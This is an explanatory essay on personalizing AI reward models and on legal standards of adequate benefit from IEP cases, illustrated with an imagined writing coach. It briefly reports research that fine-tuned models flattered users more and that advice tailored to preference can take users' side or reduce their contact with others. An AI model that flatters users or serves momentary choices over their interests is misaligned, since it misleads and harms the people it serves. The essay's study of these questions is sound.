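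$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the user is equally likely to pick either answer. If $y_1$ has a reward higher by 1, the user picks it 73 percent of the time, and if the difference is 2, 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so a choice between two bad answers can look the same in the data as a choice between two good ones.

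Suppose Marta and Theo, another inspector, each ask the coach about a weak opening paragraph and see the same three answers. One is a finished paragraph, ready to paste. Another is their own draft with corrections and comments, and the last consists of two questions that would help them find the problem themselves. It is eleven at night, and Marta ranks the finished paragraph first and the questions last. Theo ranks them the other way round. Rewards that fit their choices might be:

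| Answer | Marta's reward | Theo's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finished paragraph | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrected draft | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Questions | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Marta picks the finished paragraph over the questions with probability σ(1.8), or 86 percent, and Theo does so 14 percent of the time. If the coach has equal numbers of users like Marta and users like Theo, the pooled data split 50-50 on this pair and on the other two. A single reward model can fit those data only by giving all three answers the same reward.

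An uneven split may be worse for the minority. If 60 percent of users resemble Marta, the pooled probability rises only to 57 percent. But a coach that always gives the highest-scoring answer would then give everyone, including Theo, the finished paragraph.

A separate reward model for each user would avoid this, but it would typically need thousands of comparisons per user, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). Real users supply far fewer. PRISM is a dataset of chatbot answers rated by 1,500 people in 75 countries. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has an average of 5.7 conversations per person.

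### Shared components, personal weights

Developers can get by with less data if they assume that people differ mainly in how much they care about the same few things. The reward then becomes a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ scores the answer on one component, the same way for every user, and $w_{u,k}$ is the weight that user $u$ gives that component. A neural network learns the components from many people's choices, so they have no names, although researchers often describe one as "formality" or "conciseness" for convenience.

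Suppose the coach's reward has two components, how ready an answer is to use and how much it teaches. The finished paragraph scores 3 and 0, the corrected draft 1.5 and 1.5, and the questions 0 and 3. Marta's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and Theo's are 0.2 and 0.8. Marta's reward for the finished paragraph is therefore 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, as in the table.

For a new user, Ines, the coach needs to find only one number, her weight $a$ on readiness, since her weight on learning is $1-a$. The finished paragraph leads the questions by 3a − 3(1 − a), or 6a − 3. If Ines picks the finished paragraph in 7 of 10 such comparisons, the best estimate of its lead is ln(7/3), about 0.85, which makes $a$ about 0.64. But with only ten choices, the 95 percent interval for her underlying rate runs from about 35 to 93 percent. That allows any $a$ from 0.40 to 0.94, so her weight on learning could be as high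 as 0.60 or as low as 0.06.

Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by always choosing the comparison whose outcome their system can least predict. They report that 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate a person's weights. In a test with real users, people preferred the resulting responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67 percent of the time.

Lee and colleagues instead account for uncertainty by describing each user with several plausible sets of preferences, or components. When the components disagree about a pair of answers, the method makes its prediction less confident by dividing the lead by $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$, where $s^2$ is the weighted variance of the components' separate leads. For Marta's choice between the finished paragraph and the questions, this lowers the prediction from 86 to 73 percent. The method predicted people's choices better than every alternative they tried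 on three benchmarks.

The evidence for such methods is mixed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that ordinary pooled models match or beat personalized ones in some studies, and tries to explain when that should happen. Roughly, personalized models should do better only if the users in the data differ in every respect that could change which answer is best. If all of them valued readiness and teaching in the same proportion, their choices would reveal only the combined preference, and the coach could not serve a new user who wanted one without the other.

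The components also limit what a user can ask for by setting weights. In the example, the teaching component measures how instructive an answer looks to the people choosing. No component measures whether Marta's next unaided report is better, so she cannot ask for that by changing her weights.

### Personal rubrics and small adapters

A user can check a rubric more easily than weights on unnamed components. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to judge answers with such a rubric. The model reads a person's past choices, describes what she probably wants in the present situation, writes weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. The criteria can change with the situation, since someone may want short answers while driving and longer ones at home. In training, the model gets 1 point when it scores the person's chosen answer above the rejected one,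 and up to half a point more when another model finds that its criteria cover what the person said she wanted.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often several methods built on the same 8-billion-parameter model picked the answer the person had chosen. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge with no personal information | 56% | 52% |
| Three earlier personalized reward models | 57–58% | 57–58% |
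| One pooled Bradley-Terry model | 67% | 63% |
| Personal rubrics | 73% | 65% |
| Personal rubrics, averaged over repeated attempts and similar users | 76% | 68% |

The pooled model, which treats all users alike, easily beats three methods that distinguish between them. Personal rubrics do better still, but before the averaging, their lead over the pooled model is only a little more than twice its standard error. Individual information seems to matter, since the judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena fell from 73 to 67 percent when it used only the preferences of similar users.

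Of the methods here, a personal rubric is the most like an IEP because Marta could read it and object to it, but all of its criteria grade the AI's answers.

An adapter works inside the model. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each user, most often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a $B$ and $A$ of rank 8 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) gives the usual objective for one user:

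$$\Delta W_u^* = \arg\min_{\Delta W}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\Psi \oplus \Delta W,\ \mathcal{H}_u\big)$$

Here $\Psi$ is the frozen model, $\Delta W$ is the adapter, and $\mathcal{H}_u$ is the user's history. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the adapted model reproduces what the user did in the past. An adapter fitted to Marta's old inspection reports would learn to write the way she does, including the habits that led to her score of 4 out of 10.

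Training one adapter per user is slow, so some developers train a second network, a hypernetwork, that turns a user's history into an adapter in one step. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares this method with individually trained adapters and with a single adapter trained on all users' data. A useful personalized method should beat the single adapter, which is a sensible test given how well the pooled model did against personalized reward models.

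### Four models, compared by the people they were fitted to

Researchers often test these methods on simulated users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to real ones. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk with four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- a generic version of Llama 3.1, a small open model
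- the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' choices together
- a version fine-tuned on those choices with a short learned code for each participant
- a model that read a description of the participant before answering

Both fine-tuned versions used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It defines the reward of an answer as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

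and puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward is high when the model being trained, $\pi$, makes the answer more likely than the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, did, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds $\pi$ to the original. For the personal version, $\pi$ also sees the participant's code. That code is a weighted mix of shared pieces, much like $w_u$.

After one answer from each model, participants chose the individually tuned version in 31.8 percent of trials, the pooled version in 28.5, the generic model in 22.0 and the one with the written description in 17.7. After a full conversation, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the generic model on a scale of 0 to 100. Individual tuning added about 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people rather than on the individual.

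Answer length explains most of the written description's poor showing. Models that read one gave the shortest answers, averaging 262 characters on the first turn against 355 for the fine-tuned versions, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 57 percent. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, most of the description's disadvantage disappeared, while the individually tuned version kept an advantage over the generic model. The fine-tuned models also flattered people more. These results come from a small model with few choices from each person, and richer data might increase the gain from individual tuning.

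### Chosen, approved and good

Each of these methods is fitted to something a person chose, said or did. Developers who say that a system "aligns with the user" may have any of three targets in mind:

- what she chooses at the time, such as which answer she picks, whose advice she follows or which app she opens again
- what she approves of afterwards, when she has seen how it turned out
- what is good for her, whether or not she ever notices

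Marta chooses the finished paragraph at eleven at night. In June, when she still can't write a report on her own, she may wish the coach had asked her questions instead, or she may be glad she got the sleep. If the city is about to replace written reports with a checklist app, learning to write them would do her little good, even if she were proud of it.

Different measures of what people choose can also disagree. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people's ratings and the prices they said they would pay identified the same favorite model in 72 percent of cases. Ratings and prices matched behavior, measured by which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to it, in only 30 to 39 percent of cases. A developer who trains on engagement will often favor a different model from one who trains on ratings.

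### Should a system give people what they prefer?

One reason to defer to Marta is that she knows her deadlines, her ambitions and how tired she is, while the company sees only a few paragraphs of her writing. Even if the company did know better, most people think adults are entitled to make bad decisions about their own lives. And when the company earns money from her subscription, its view of what is good for her may become biased toward what is good for sales.

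Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, adds an argument from fairness. Averaging preferences still involves value judgments, because it imposes the majority's on everyone else. Someone with minority tastes in several areas, such as formality and level of detail, gets a worse product in all of them. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30 percent from personalization on the LaMP benchmark. In tests with live users, Kirk and colleagues found that personalization had a far smaller advantage over pooled training, so its practical benefit may be more modest than the argument suggests.

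Preferences can nonetheless be a poor guide. They may be incomplete. Most people have no settled view on how often a writing coach should ask questions, and may form one only when they are shown two options. Preferences also change, and Gârbacea, who favors personalization, points out that what people want from an answer varies with their expertise, urgency and mood. The system itself may cause some of the change. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier work which found that recommender systems can shape people's preferences as well as adapt to them.

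A preference can also rest on a mistake. A student may believe that reading a worked answer teaches as much as solving the problem. Someone may prefer advice that takes their side in a quarrel. Cheng, a researcher quoted by Stanford University (2026), worries that people who rely on such advice will get worse at handling uncomfortable situations. People also adjust their wishes to what they think they can have. Congress named low expectations as an obstacle in special education, and a teenager whom nobody expected to live alone may not ask to learn to cook.

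Preferences can seem more or less stable depending on how one asks about them. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the description of ideal AI behavior they had written two years earlier, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. When offered the chance to edit it, 47 percent did, mostly in small ways. General wishes may last for years, while a person's choice between two answers may change from hour to hour. This is a reason to give general wishes more weight, though it doesn't show that they are wise.

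The standard objection to any system that looks past a person's choices is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with her decisions for her own good without her consent. A coach would be paternalistic in this sense if it quietly withheld finished paragraphs from Marta because its developer thought she ought to learn.

One reply is that the coach would be serving Marta's own aim, since she said when she signed up that she wanted to learn. A coach that reminds her of this is holding her to her goal, as a gym partner might. This reply works only while she still has that goal. The coach can't tell from her clicks whether she has changed her mind since January, wants an exception tonight, or lacks the willpower to keep going. It can ask her, which takes little effort, or offer the questions first and keep the finished paragraph one tap away.

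Defenders of a welfare target also argue that no design is neutral. A coach has to offer some answer first, and it shapes Marta's habits whether it was trained on her late-night choices or her June reports. This is true, but it justifies less than they sometimes suggest. Needing a default doesn't entitle a developer to refuse requests for something else or to hide the alternatives.

An IEP team may set a reading goal that an eight-year-old dislikes, because adults have authority over children's schooling and the law gives parents a say in how schools use that authority. Nobody has that authority over Marta. The IEP analogy supports asking what she needs and measuring whether she gets it, but not overruling her.

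Participants in PRISM-X gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that rely on what people deliberately tell a system, such as ratings or stated preferences, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits. Developers who want to serve users' long-term interests would probably do better to ask about those interests than to infer them from a personality profile.

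### Twenty minutes of advice

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured all three targets in the same people. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The model had demographics and survey answers for half of this group. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, everyone reported what they had done and how they were doing.

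GPT-4o's advice strongly affected what people chose to do. Of those who discussed a personal problem with it, 75.6 percent said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who discussed hobbies. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62 percent followed it. Personal information raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

However, people who had discussed a serious problem later approved of the advice about as much as people who had discussed their hobbies. Approval was measured by asking whether the advice had made them feel better. In both groups, those who followed the advice rated it about a point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't.

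Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes discussing their troubles. At follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. People whose model had personal information scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those whose model had none. This favors personalization, but it only brought them level with the hobby group.

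The trial covers one conversation with one model, people reported their own behavior, and a filter removed the rare harmful message before anyone saw it. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one was better than not. The follow-up also came after only three weeks, and somebody who took good advice about retraining as a nurse might be tired and short of money then but better off in five years. The trial does show that a developer could have counted how often users followed advice, seen a gain of 16 percentage points, and wrongly concluded that users were doing better.

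The timing of the measurement also matters. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who chatted briefly with an AI about emotional topics reported more momentary happiness than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. There's no reason to doubt this, but the British hobby group also felt better than the advice groups right after talking, and the difference was gone two or three weeks later.

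Over longer periods, what people keep choosing may even be associated with lower wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, of whom 439 answered again about a year later. Sustained use of the app for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. People who are becoming lonelier may turn to a companion app for that reason, and nearly two thirds of the users didn't answer the second time, which the analysis could only partly correct for.

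Akbulut and colleagues found a hint of the same thing in a randomized trial. After five days of relationship advice from a chatbot, people in the memory group and the group without personalization were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The group whose chatbot had a survey profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. Personalization can't have been the main cause, since the drop also appeared without it. But ratings of the chatbot rose all week, so a developer who looked only at them would have missed the drop.

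### The same answer for two different people

Even someone who judges only the answer will judge it differently depending on what they know about the person who receives it. Advice to put every spare dollar toward credit card debt may be fine for a salaried engineer but dangerous for someone who needs that money for insulin.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to ordinary questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, covering 14 facts such as income, debt and health. A judging model then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile provided.

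When rated without a client profile, the answers averaged about 5, or safe. The same answers fell to 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable clients, and stayed at 5 or rose toward 6 for clients with low vulnerability. The generic rating was therefore much too generous for highly vulnerable clients and a little too strict for those with low vulnerability.

To test whether users could get better answers by saying more about themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal facts to each question. For highly vulnerable clients, the rating rose from 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that users said they would mention. The two lists largely overlapped, which suggests that people have a fair idea of what matters and that a few facts are not enough.

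The judge in this study was a language model, and nobody checked its ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers, so there is little reason to trust the exact scores. The direction of the difference is more believable because it was the same for three models and two subject areas. The difference also means that two developers can both claim to score "the quality of the answer" and disagree by two points out of seven because only one of their judges has read the user's file.

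### What developers say they want for users

The largest developers say their models should do more than please people in the moment. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse that reliance on reflection. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to help users instead of flattering them and to support users' ties to other people.

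Anthropic's reflection test checks a user's choices against what she would approve of on reflection, which is a reasonable compromise between the two sides of the paternalism argument. But both documents describe how a model should act in a conversation. Neither sets a baseline, a target or a date for any individual user, so she could not use them to check whether the company had served her long-term interests.

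### Scoring answers and measuring people

The objectives in this section have a common form. Whether the developer uses weights, rubrics or an adapter, the quantity that training improves is a function of the request and the answer, $r_u(x, y)$. An IEP goal has no term for the answer. It compares the child's state at two times:

$$s_{\text{later}} - s_{\text{baseline}} \ \ge\ \text{target}$$

A reward model can predict perfectly which answers Marta likes even if $s$ never changes. Ziems and colleagues similarly argue that evaluation has to cover not only what a system can do but also how it changes people's capacities, agency and wellbeing.

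Some AI researchers do measure effects on the person. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of Sunnie, a wellbeing chatbot for college students whose designers wanted it to encourage contact with other people and not only with AI. The trial tests a finished product, however, and doesn't supply the signal that trains the chatbot from one message to the next.

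There are good practical reasons for this. A reward has to arrive quickly and be tied to a particular answer. Marta's June score does neither, because it comes after hundreds of answers and also reflects whatever else happened to her that spring. The score is also noisy. Luettgau and colleagues needed about two thousand people to detect a wellbeing difference of 0.05, and no developer could detect an effect that small in a single user.

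A company could still use the two kinds of measurement together. It could randomly assign a few hundred volunteers to coaches trained on different rewards and ask them to write reports unaided in January and June. If the coach trained on users' picks got higher ratings but its users' writing improved no more than the other volunteers' did, the company would know that its reward was the wrong one for people like Marta, without having to test every subscriber.

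## How much benefit is enough

A trial like that could show that users of one coach gained half a checklist item more than other users, but it couldn't show whether half an item is enough. American courts have faced a similar question since the first lawsuits over IEPs. A school owes each eligible child an "appropriate" education, which could mean a great deal of help or very little. The Supreme Court has ruled twice on how much help the word requires.

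### Amy Rowley's interpreter

Amy Rowley was a deaf first grader in Peekskill, New York, who had a little hearing and read lips very well. The opinions in *Rowley*, which FindLaw reproduces, describe her school's efforts to accommodate her. Before she arrived, several administrators took a course in sign-language interpretation, and the principal's office got a teletype machine to reach her parents, who were also deaf. Her IEP placed her in a regular class with an FM hearing aid, an hour a day with a tutor for the deaf and three hours a week with a speech therapist.

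Her parents wanted a sign-language interpreter in all her academic classes, in place of some of this help. The school refused. An interpreter had spent two weeks in her kindergarten class and reported that she didn't need him, and she was doing better than the average child in her class.

The parents sued and won in the lower courts. The trial judge found that Amy understood much less of what went on in class than she would have if she could hear. He held that the law entitled her to a chance to reach her full potential that matched the chance other children had. In effect, he required

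$$\text{potential}_{\text{Amy}} - \text{performance}_{\text{Amy}} \ \le\ \text{potential}_{\text{others}} - \text{performance}_{\text{others}}$$

so that her shortfall would be no larger than that of children without disabilities.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Rehnquist, who wrote for five of the six, called this standard "entirely unworkable" because it required "impossible measurements and comparisons". He also thought "equal" was the wrong word, because giving a deaf child only the services that hearing children get would be too little, and making schools maximize every child's potential would go further than Congress intended. The majority rejected self-sufficiency as a standard too, although members of Congress had often mentioned it, because many children with mild disabilities would become self-sufficient without any help from the state and some with severe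 disabilities never would.

The majority required a plan "reasonably calculated to enable the child to receive educational benefits". For a child in regular classes, the plan should generally enable passing marks and promotion from grade to grade. Amy had both, so her parents lost, although the majority cautioned in a footnote that promotion doesn't automatically prove that a child's education is appropriate.

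Justice White objected in dissent that the majority's test would let a school give a deaf child "a teacher with a loud voice", since she would get some benefit from that. He wanted an equal opportunity to learn wherever that was reasonably possible, and thought Amy didn't have one. Justice Blackmun favored nearly the same standard, a roughly equal opportunity, but voted against Amy because he thought her services as a whole already provided it.

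### Endrew's repeated goals

*Rowley* left open what a school owes a child who can't keep up with the regular grade. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District RE–1* (2017). Endrew, an autistic boy in Colorado, attended public school from preschool through fourth grade. His teachers described him as funny and sweet-natured, but he also screamed in class, climbed over furniture and other children, and was terrified of flies, spills and public restrooms. His IEPs carried over largely the same goals from year to year, which his parents took as a sign that he wasn't making progress.

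In April 2010 the district proposed a fifth-grade plan that looked to the boy's parents much like his old ones. They moved him to a private school for autistic children, which wrote a plan for his most disruptive behaviors and made his academic goals more demanding. Within months he was behaving much better and making academic progress he hadn't made before. His parents asked the district to pay the tuition.

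Endrew's parents lost at every stage before the Supreme Court. The trial judge admitted that Endrew's record "did not reveal immense educational growth", but saw at least minimal progress in the yearly changes to the boy's objectives, and reasoned that a similar plan would produce similar progress. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed. It had long required only a benefit "merely more than *de minimis*", or more than trivial.

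The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. It held that a school must offer a plan reasonably calculated to let the child make "progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances."

### Four standards

The two cases produced four candidates for how much a plan must offer:

| Standard | Who argued for it or applied it | What the plan must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Any benefit | Endrew's school district | Some benefit, as opposed to none |
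| More than trivial benefit | The Tenth Circuit | Slightly more than a token gain |
| Appropriate progress | The Supreme Court, in *Endrew F.* | Progress that suits this child's circumstances |
| Equal opportunity | Amy's and Endrew's parents | Opportunities substantially equal to those of children without disabilities |

Endrew's district based its "any benefit" standard on a passage in *Rowley* about instruction that confers "some educational benefit". The U.S. Supreme Court replied that *Rowley* had also called it difficult to say when benefits are sufficient, and had declined to adopt a single test. It would have been easy to say if any benefit were enough. Amy was doing so well that the Court had no reason in 1982 to define the minimum precisely.

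The Court rejected the Tenth Circuit's standard for requiring too little progress. The statute's goal is generally grade-level work for a child who can manage it in a regular classroom. The Court thought it made no sense for the same statute to allow barely more than no progress for a child who can't. It wrote that a student who makes so little progress from year to year "can hardly be said to have been offered an ...".

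The Court relied mostly on *Rowley* to reject the equal opportunity standard. Congress had amended the statute several times since 1982 without materially changing its definition of an appropriate education, so the justices declined to adopt a standard that *Rowley* had rejected. That reasoning is about how judges should treat a statute, so it gives AI developers no reason to ignore equality. But the older objection, that nobody can measure what equal opportunity requires, also applies to developers.

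Before 2017, a child's rights depended partly on where the family lived. Connolly and Wasserman (2021), in *Has Endrew F. improved the chances of proving a FAPE violation*, used an earlier legal analysis to rank the regional appeals courts. Five courts, including Endrew's, required some benefit or more than trivial benefit. Four required "meaningful" benefit. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, required meaningful benefit relative to the child's potential.

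### Is "appropriate" circular?

The law promises an appropriate education, and the Court said this means appropriate progress. Zirkel (2026), in *The Impact of Endrew F*, calls this circular and suggests that a polarized Court agreed unanimously because the word "appropriate" is flexible.

The criticism of that one word is fair, but the rest of the standard has some content. It requires a plan to aim at more than trivial progress, so a list of services isn't enough. The Court also gave some guidance on how much progress to aim for. A child in regular classes should usually advance from grade to grade. If that isn't a reasonable prospect, the plan must still be "appropriately ambitious", and every child should have a chance at "challenging objectives".

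None of this gives a team a single target. The growth formula can produce 72, 87 or 102 words per minute for the same child, depending on the growth rate the team uses, and a team could defend any of these as appropriate. The Court also didn't say, as Zirkel points out, what it expects for a child who spends part of the day outside the regular class but could do grade-level work.

The standard may be more useful for making schools explain their decisions than for setting a minimum amount of progress. By the time a dispute reaches court, the justices wrote, judges may expect the school to give a "cogent and responsive explanation" of its decisions. Endrew's district would have to explain why goals that he had repeatedly failed to reach were right for another year. A judge can evaluate that explanation without knowing exactly how much progress Endrew should have made. In practice, only seven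 of the 82 decisions that Zirkel analyzed mentioned this expectation.

### Judging a plan by what people could foresee

Both rulings use the words "reasonably calculated". The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Endrew F.* that writing a plan requires a "prospective judgment", and that a judge should require the plan to be reasonable, not ideal. Most federal appeals courts take this to mean that they should judge a plan by what the team knew or could have known when writing it.

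Suppose Owen had made no progress all year because of a hearing problem that none of his tests had suggested. His plan would still have been reasonable. But if the evaluation had reported the problem and the team had ignored it, the plan would have been unreasonable, even if Owen had learned to read because his grandmother taught him every evening.

There is a good case for this rule, because no school can guarantee that a child will learn, and a district that had to pay for every disappointing year would have a strong incentive to write easy goals.

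But courts don't always apply the rule evenly. According to Zirkel, they often accept a child's progress as evidence that the plan was good, but refuse to treat a lack of progress as evidence that it was bad unless the team could have foreseen it. The First Circuit defended this difference in a 2008 case, reasoning that an IEP is "a snapshot, not a retrospective".

As a matter of probability, evidence can't work in only one direction. Let $G$ mean that the plan was good and $A$ that the child advanced. Then

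$$P(G) = P(G \mid A)\,P(A) + P(G \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Before anyone knows the result, the probability that a plan was good is a weighted average of the probabilities after success and after failure. So if success raises the probability, failure must lower it.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 plans are good, and 80 percent of children with good plans make progress, as do 40 percent of children with poor ones, since children learn some things anyway. Then 68 children make progress, and 56 of them, or 82 percent, had good plans. Of the 32 who don't, 14, or 44 percent, had good plans. So seeing a child make progress raises the estimated chance that the plan was good by 12 points from the initial 70 percent, while seeing no progress lowers it by 26.

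The First Circuit is still correct on the narrower point that a lack of progress doesn't *necessarily* show that a plan was inadequate. In the example, 14 of the 32 children who didn't make progress had good plans. But 12 of the 68 who did make progress had poor plans, so progress doesn't necessarily show that a plan was adequate either. A court that counts only progress as evidence of a plan's quality favors the school.

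The rule is stricter over several years than in any single year, because the team writing each new plan knows if the previous year went badly. If Endrew missed a goal in third grade, that might have been bad luck. But if he missed it again in fourth grade and the team offered him the same goal and the same teaching in fifth, it could hardly call a third failure unforeseeable.

The company behind the writing coach gets new data every evening, so it should not be able to claim ignorance for nearly as long as a school can. This holds only if the company collects the right data, including how its users write without the coach. If it never checks this, it could always say that it had no warning. A standard based on foresight would therefore also have to require developers to collect this data.

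### What happened in court afterwards

*Endrew F.* has so far made little visible difference to how often parents win, though many advocates expected it to help them. Zirkel searched for court decisions from March 2019 to March 2025 that applied the new standard and drew a random sample of 82. Because a few decisions judged more than one plan, the sample contained 90 rulings. School districts won 71 of them, or 79 percent. Zirkel's earlier analysis of the first two years after *Endrew F.* put the figure at 82 percent. In *The IDEA Demands More*, Moran (2020) found that districts won 115 of 146 rulings in the first three years, also 79 percent.

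Moran also identified 83 rulings in which a federal court applied the new standard to a dispute already decided under the old one. In six of these, the court overturned a win for the district, including in Endrew's own case, which the trial court decided in his favor in 2018. In three others, the court overturned a win for the parents, which would be surprising if the standard had only gone up.

To test whether *Endrew F.* changed outcomes, Connolly and Wasserman compared 106 trial-court cases decided before it with 80 decided after it. All 186 had begun before the ruling. Courts found violations in a slightly smaller share of the later cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. Autism cases showed no detectable change either. The sample was large enough to detect a rise from 40 to 60 percent, but probably not one from 40 to 50. Connolly and Wasserman don't consider the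 smaller rise especially consequential, though it might matter to parents deciding whether to sue.

Lower courts have mostly repeated the central holding and paid little attention to the language about ambition. Of the 142 cases in Moran's study, 95 percent cited the holding, 30 percent mentioned appropriate ambition, and 18 percent mentioned challenging objectives. In Zirkel's newer sample, judges most often cited the remark that a plan need only be reasonable, not ideal. The First Circuit has held that "ambitious" and "challenging" only help define appropriate progress and aren't separate tests.

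Connolly and Wasserman suggest that regulators could require every IEP to explain how its objectives are ambitious for that particular child. This would make the language harder for courts to ignore, though a school could meet the requirement with a stock sentence.

### What win rates cannot show

It would be a mistake to conclude from a steady 79 percent that the new standard had no effect. Most disputes never reach a judge, and a change in the law can affect which ones do. In the following invented example, a higher standard doubles the number of disputed plans that fall short:

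| | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed plans | 100 | 100 |
| Inadequate plans | 20 | 40 |
| Inadequate plans that end in a settlement | 10 | 30 |
| Adequate plans that end in a settlement | 40 | 20 |
| Cases that reach a judge | 50 | 50 |
| District wins, if judges make no mistakes | 40 (80%) | 40 (80%) |

Twenty more families with an inadequate plan get a settlement under the new standard, but the districts' win rate stays the same because the districts settle more of the cases they would have lost.

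Zirkel doubts that settlements explain the real figures, because the chance of winning is only one of several reasons for settling, and many of the cases that disappear before a ruling were withdrawn or abandoned. Zirkel also sees no evidence that the settlement rate changed after *Endrew F.* These are good reasons not to assume that settlements hide a large effect. But an unchanged settlement rate doesn't rule out a large hidden effect, since half of the disputes in the example settle under both standards.

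Win rates also come from only a few hundred rulings, which can't show whether schools wrote better plans for the other seven million children after 2017. The rates depend partly on which side has to prove its case. And a win for the district means that its plan met a legal minimum, but doesn't measure how much the child learned.

A developer would have the same problem if it treated a steady number of complaints or refunds as evidence that its product was serving people well. The count would leave out users who gave up without complaining or asking for a refund.

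### Do higher goals help?

The Court assumed that ambition is good for children. Two studies by special education researchers in the 1980s support this, with some qualifications.

In *The Importance of Goal Ambitiousness and Goal Mastery to Student Achievement* (1985), Fuchs, Fuchs and Deno compared special education students whose teachers set them reading goals of varying difficulty. Students with more ambitious goals achieved more, but reaching the goal was not associated with higher achievement. The study can't show that the goals caused the difference, because teachers may have set higher goals for students who would have done well anyway. It does suggest that the share of goals a school meets is a poor measure of its teaching.

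Fuchs, Fuchs and Hamlett then ran an experiment, reported in *Effects of Alternative Goal Structures within Curriculum-Based Measurement* (1989), that randomly assigned special education teachers to three groups for 15 weeks of mathematics. One group taught as usual. Another measured students' progress regularly with short tests. The third took the same measurements and also had to raise a student's goal if the student was improving faster than the goal assumed.

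Teachers with a rule for raising goals raised them for 15 of their 30 students, while teachers who only measured progress did so for one of 30. The first group's students gained about half a standard deviation more on achievement tests. Both groups of teachers had the same kind of data, so the advantage probably came from the rule.

That is a large effect for such an easy change, though it comes from a small trial in one subject. The rule applied only to students who were ahead of schedule, so the experiment doesn't show that a harder goal helps a child who is struggling with the current one. A teacher who applied the rule to reading scores would need many weeks of them, or she might raise a child's goal because of one lucky month.

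A company could easily build such a rule into software. If Marta met eight checklist items without help in March, the coach could suggest nine. It would have to be a suggestion, because she may be satisfied with eight.

### Two users of the writing coach

The same product can meet some of the four standards and fail others. Marta's unaided reports met 4 of the 10 items on her department's checklist in January. Suppose they meet 5 in June, and that Ines, who learned English as an adult, goes from 1 to 4 over the same months. Both are still below the roughly 8 items the department expects of any inspector.

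| Standard | Marta (4 to 5) | Ines (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Any benefit | Met | Met |
| More than trivial benefit | Doubtful, since one item could be chance | Met |
| Appropriate progress | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Equal opportunity | Behind Ines if gains count | Behind Marta if final scores count |

The "any benefit" standard is close to useless here because almost anyone who writes reports for six months will improve a little, and the company could take credit for all of it. A "more than trivial" standard at least requires the company to find out how much scores vary by chance.

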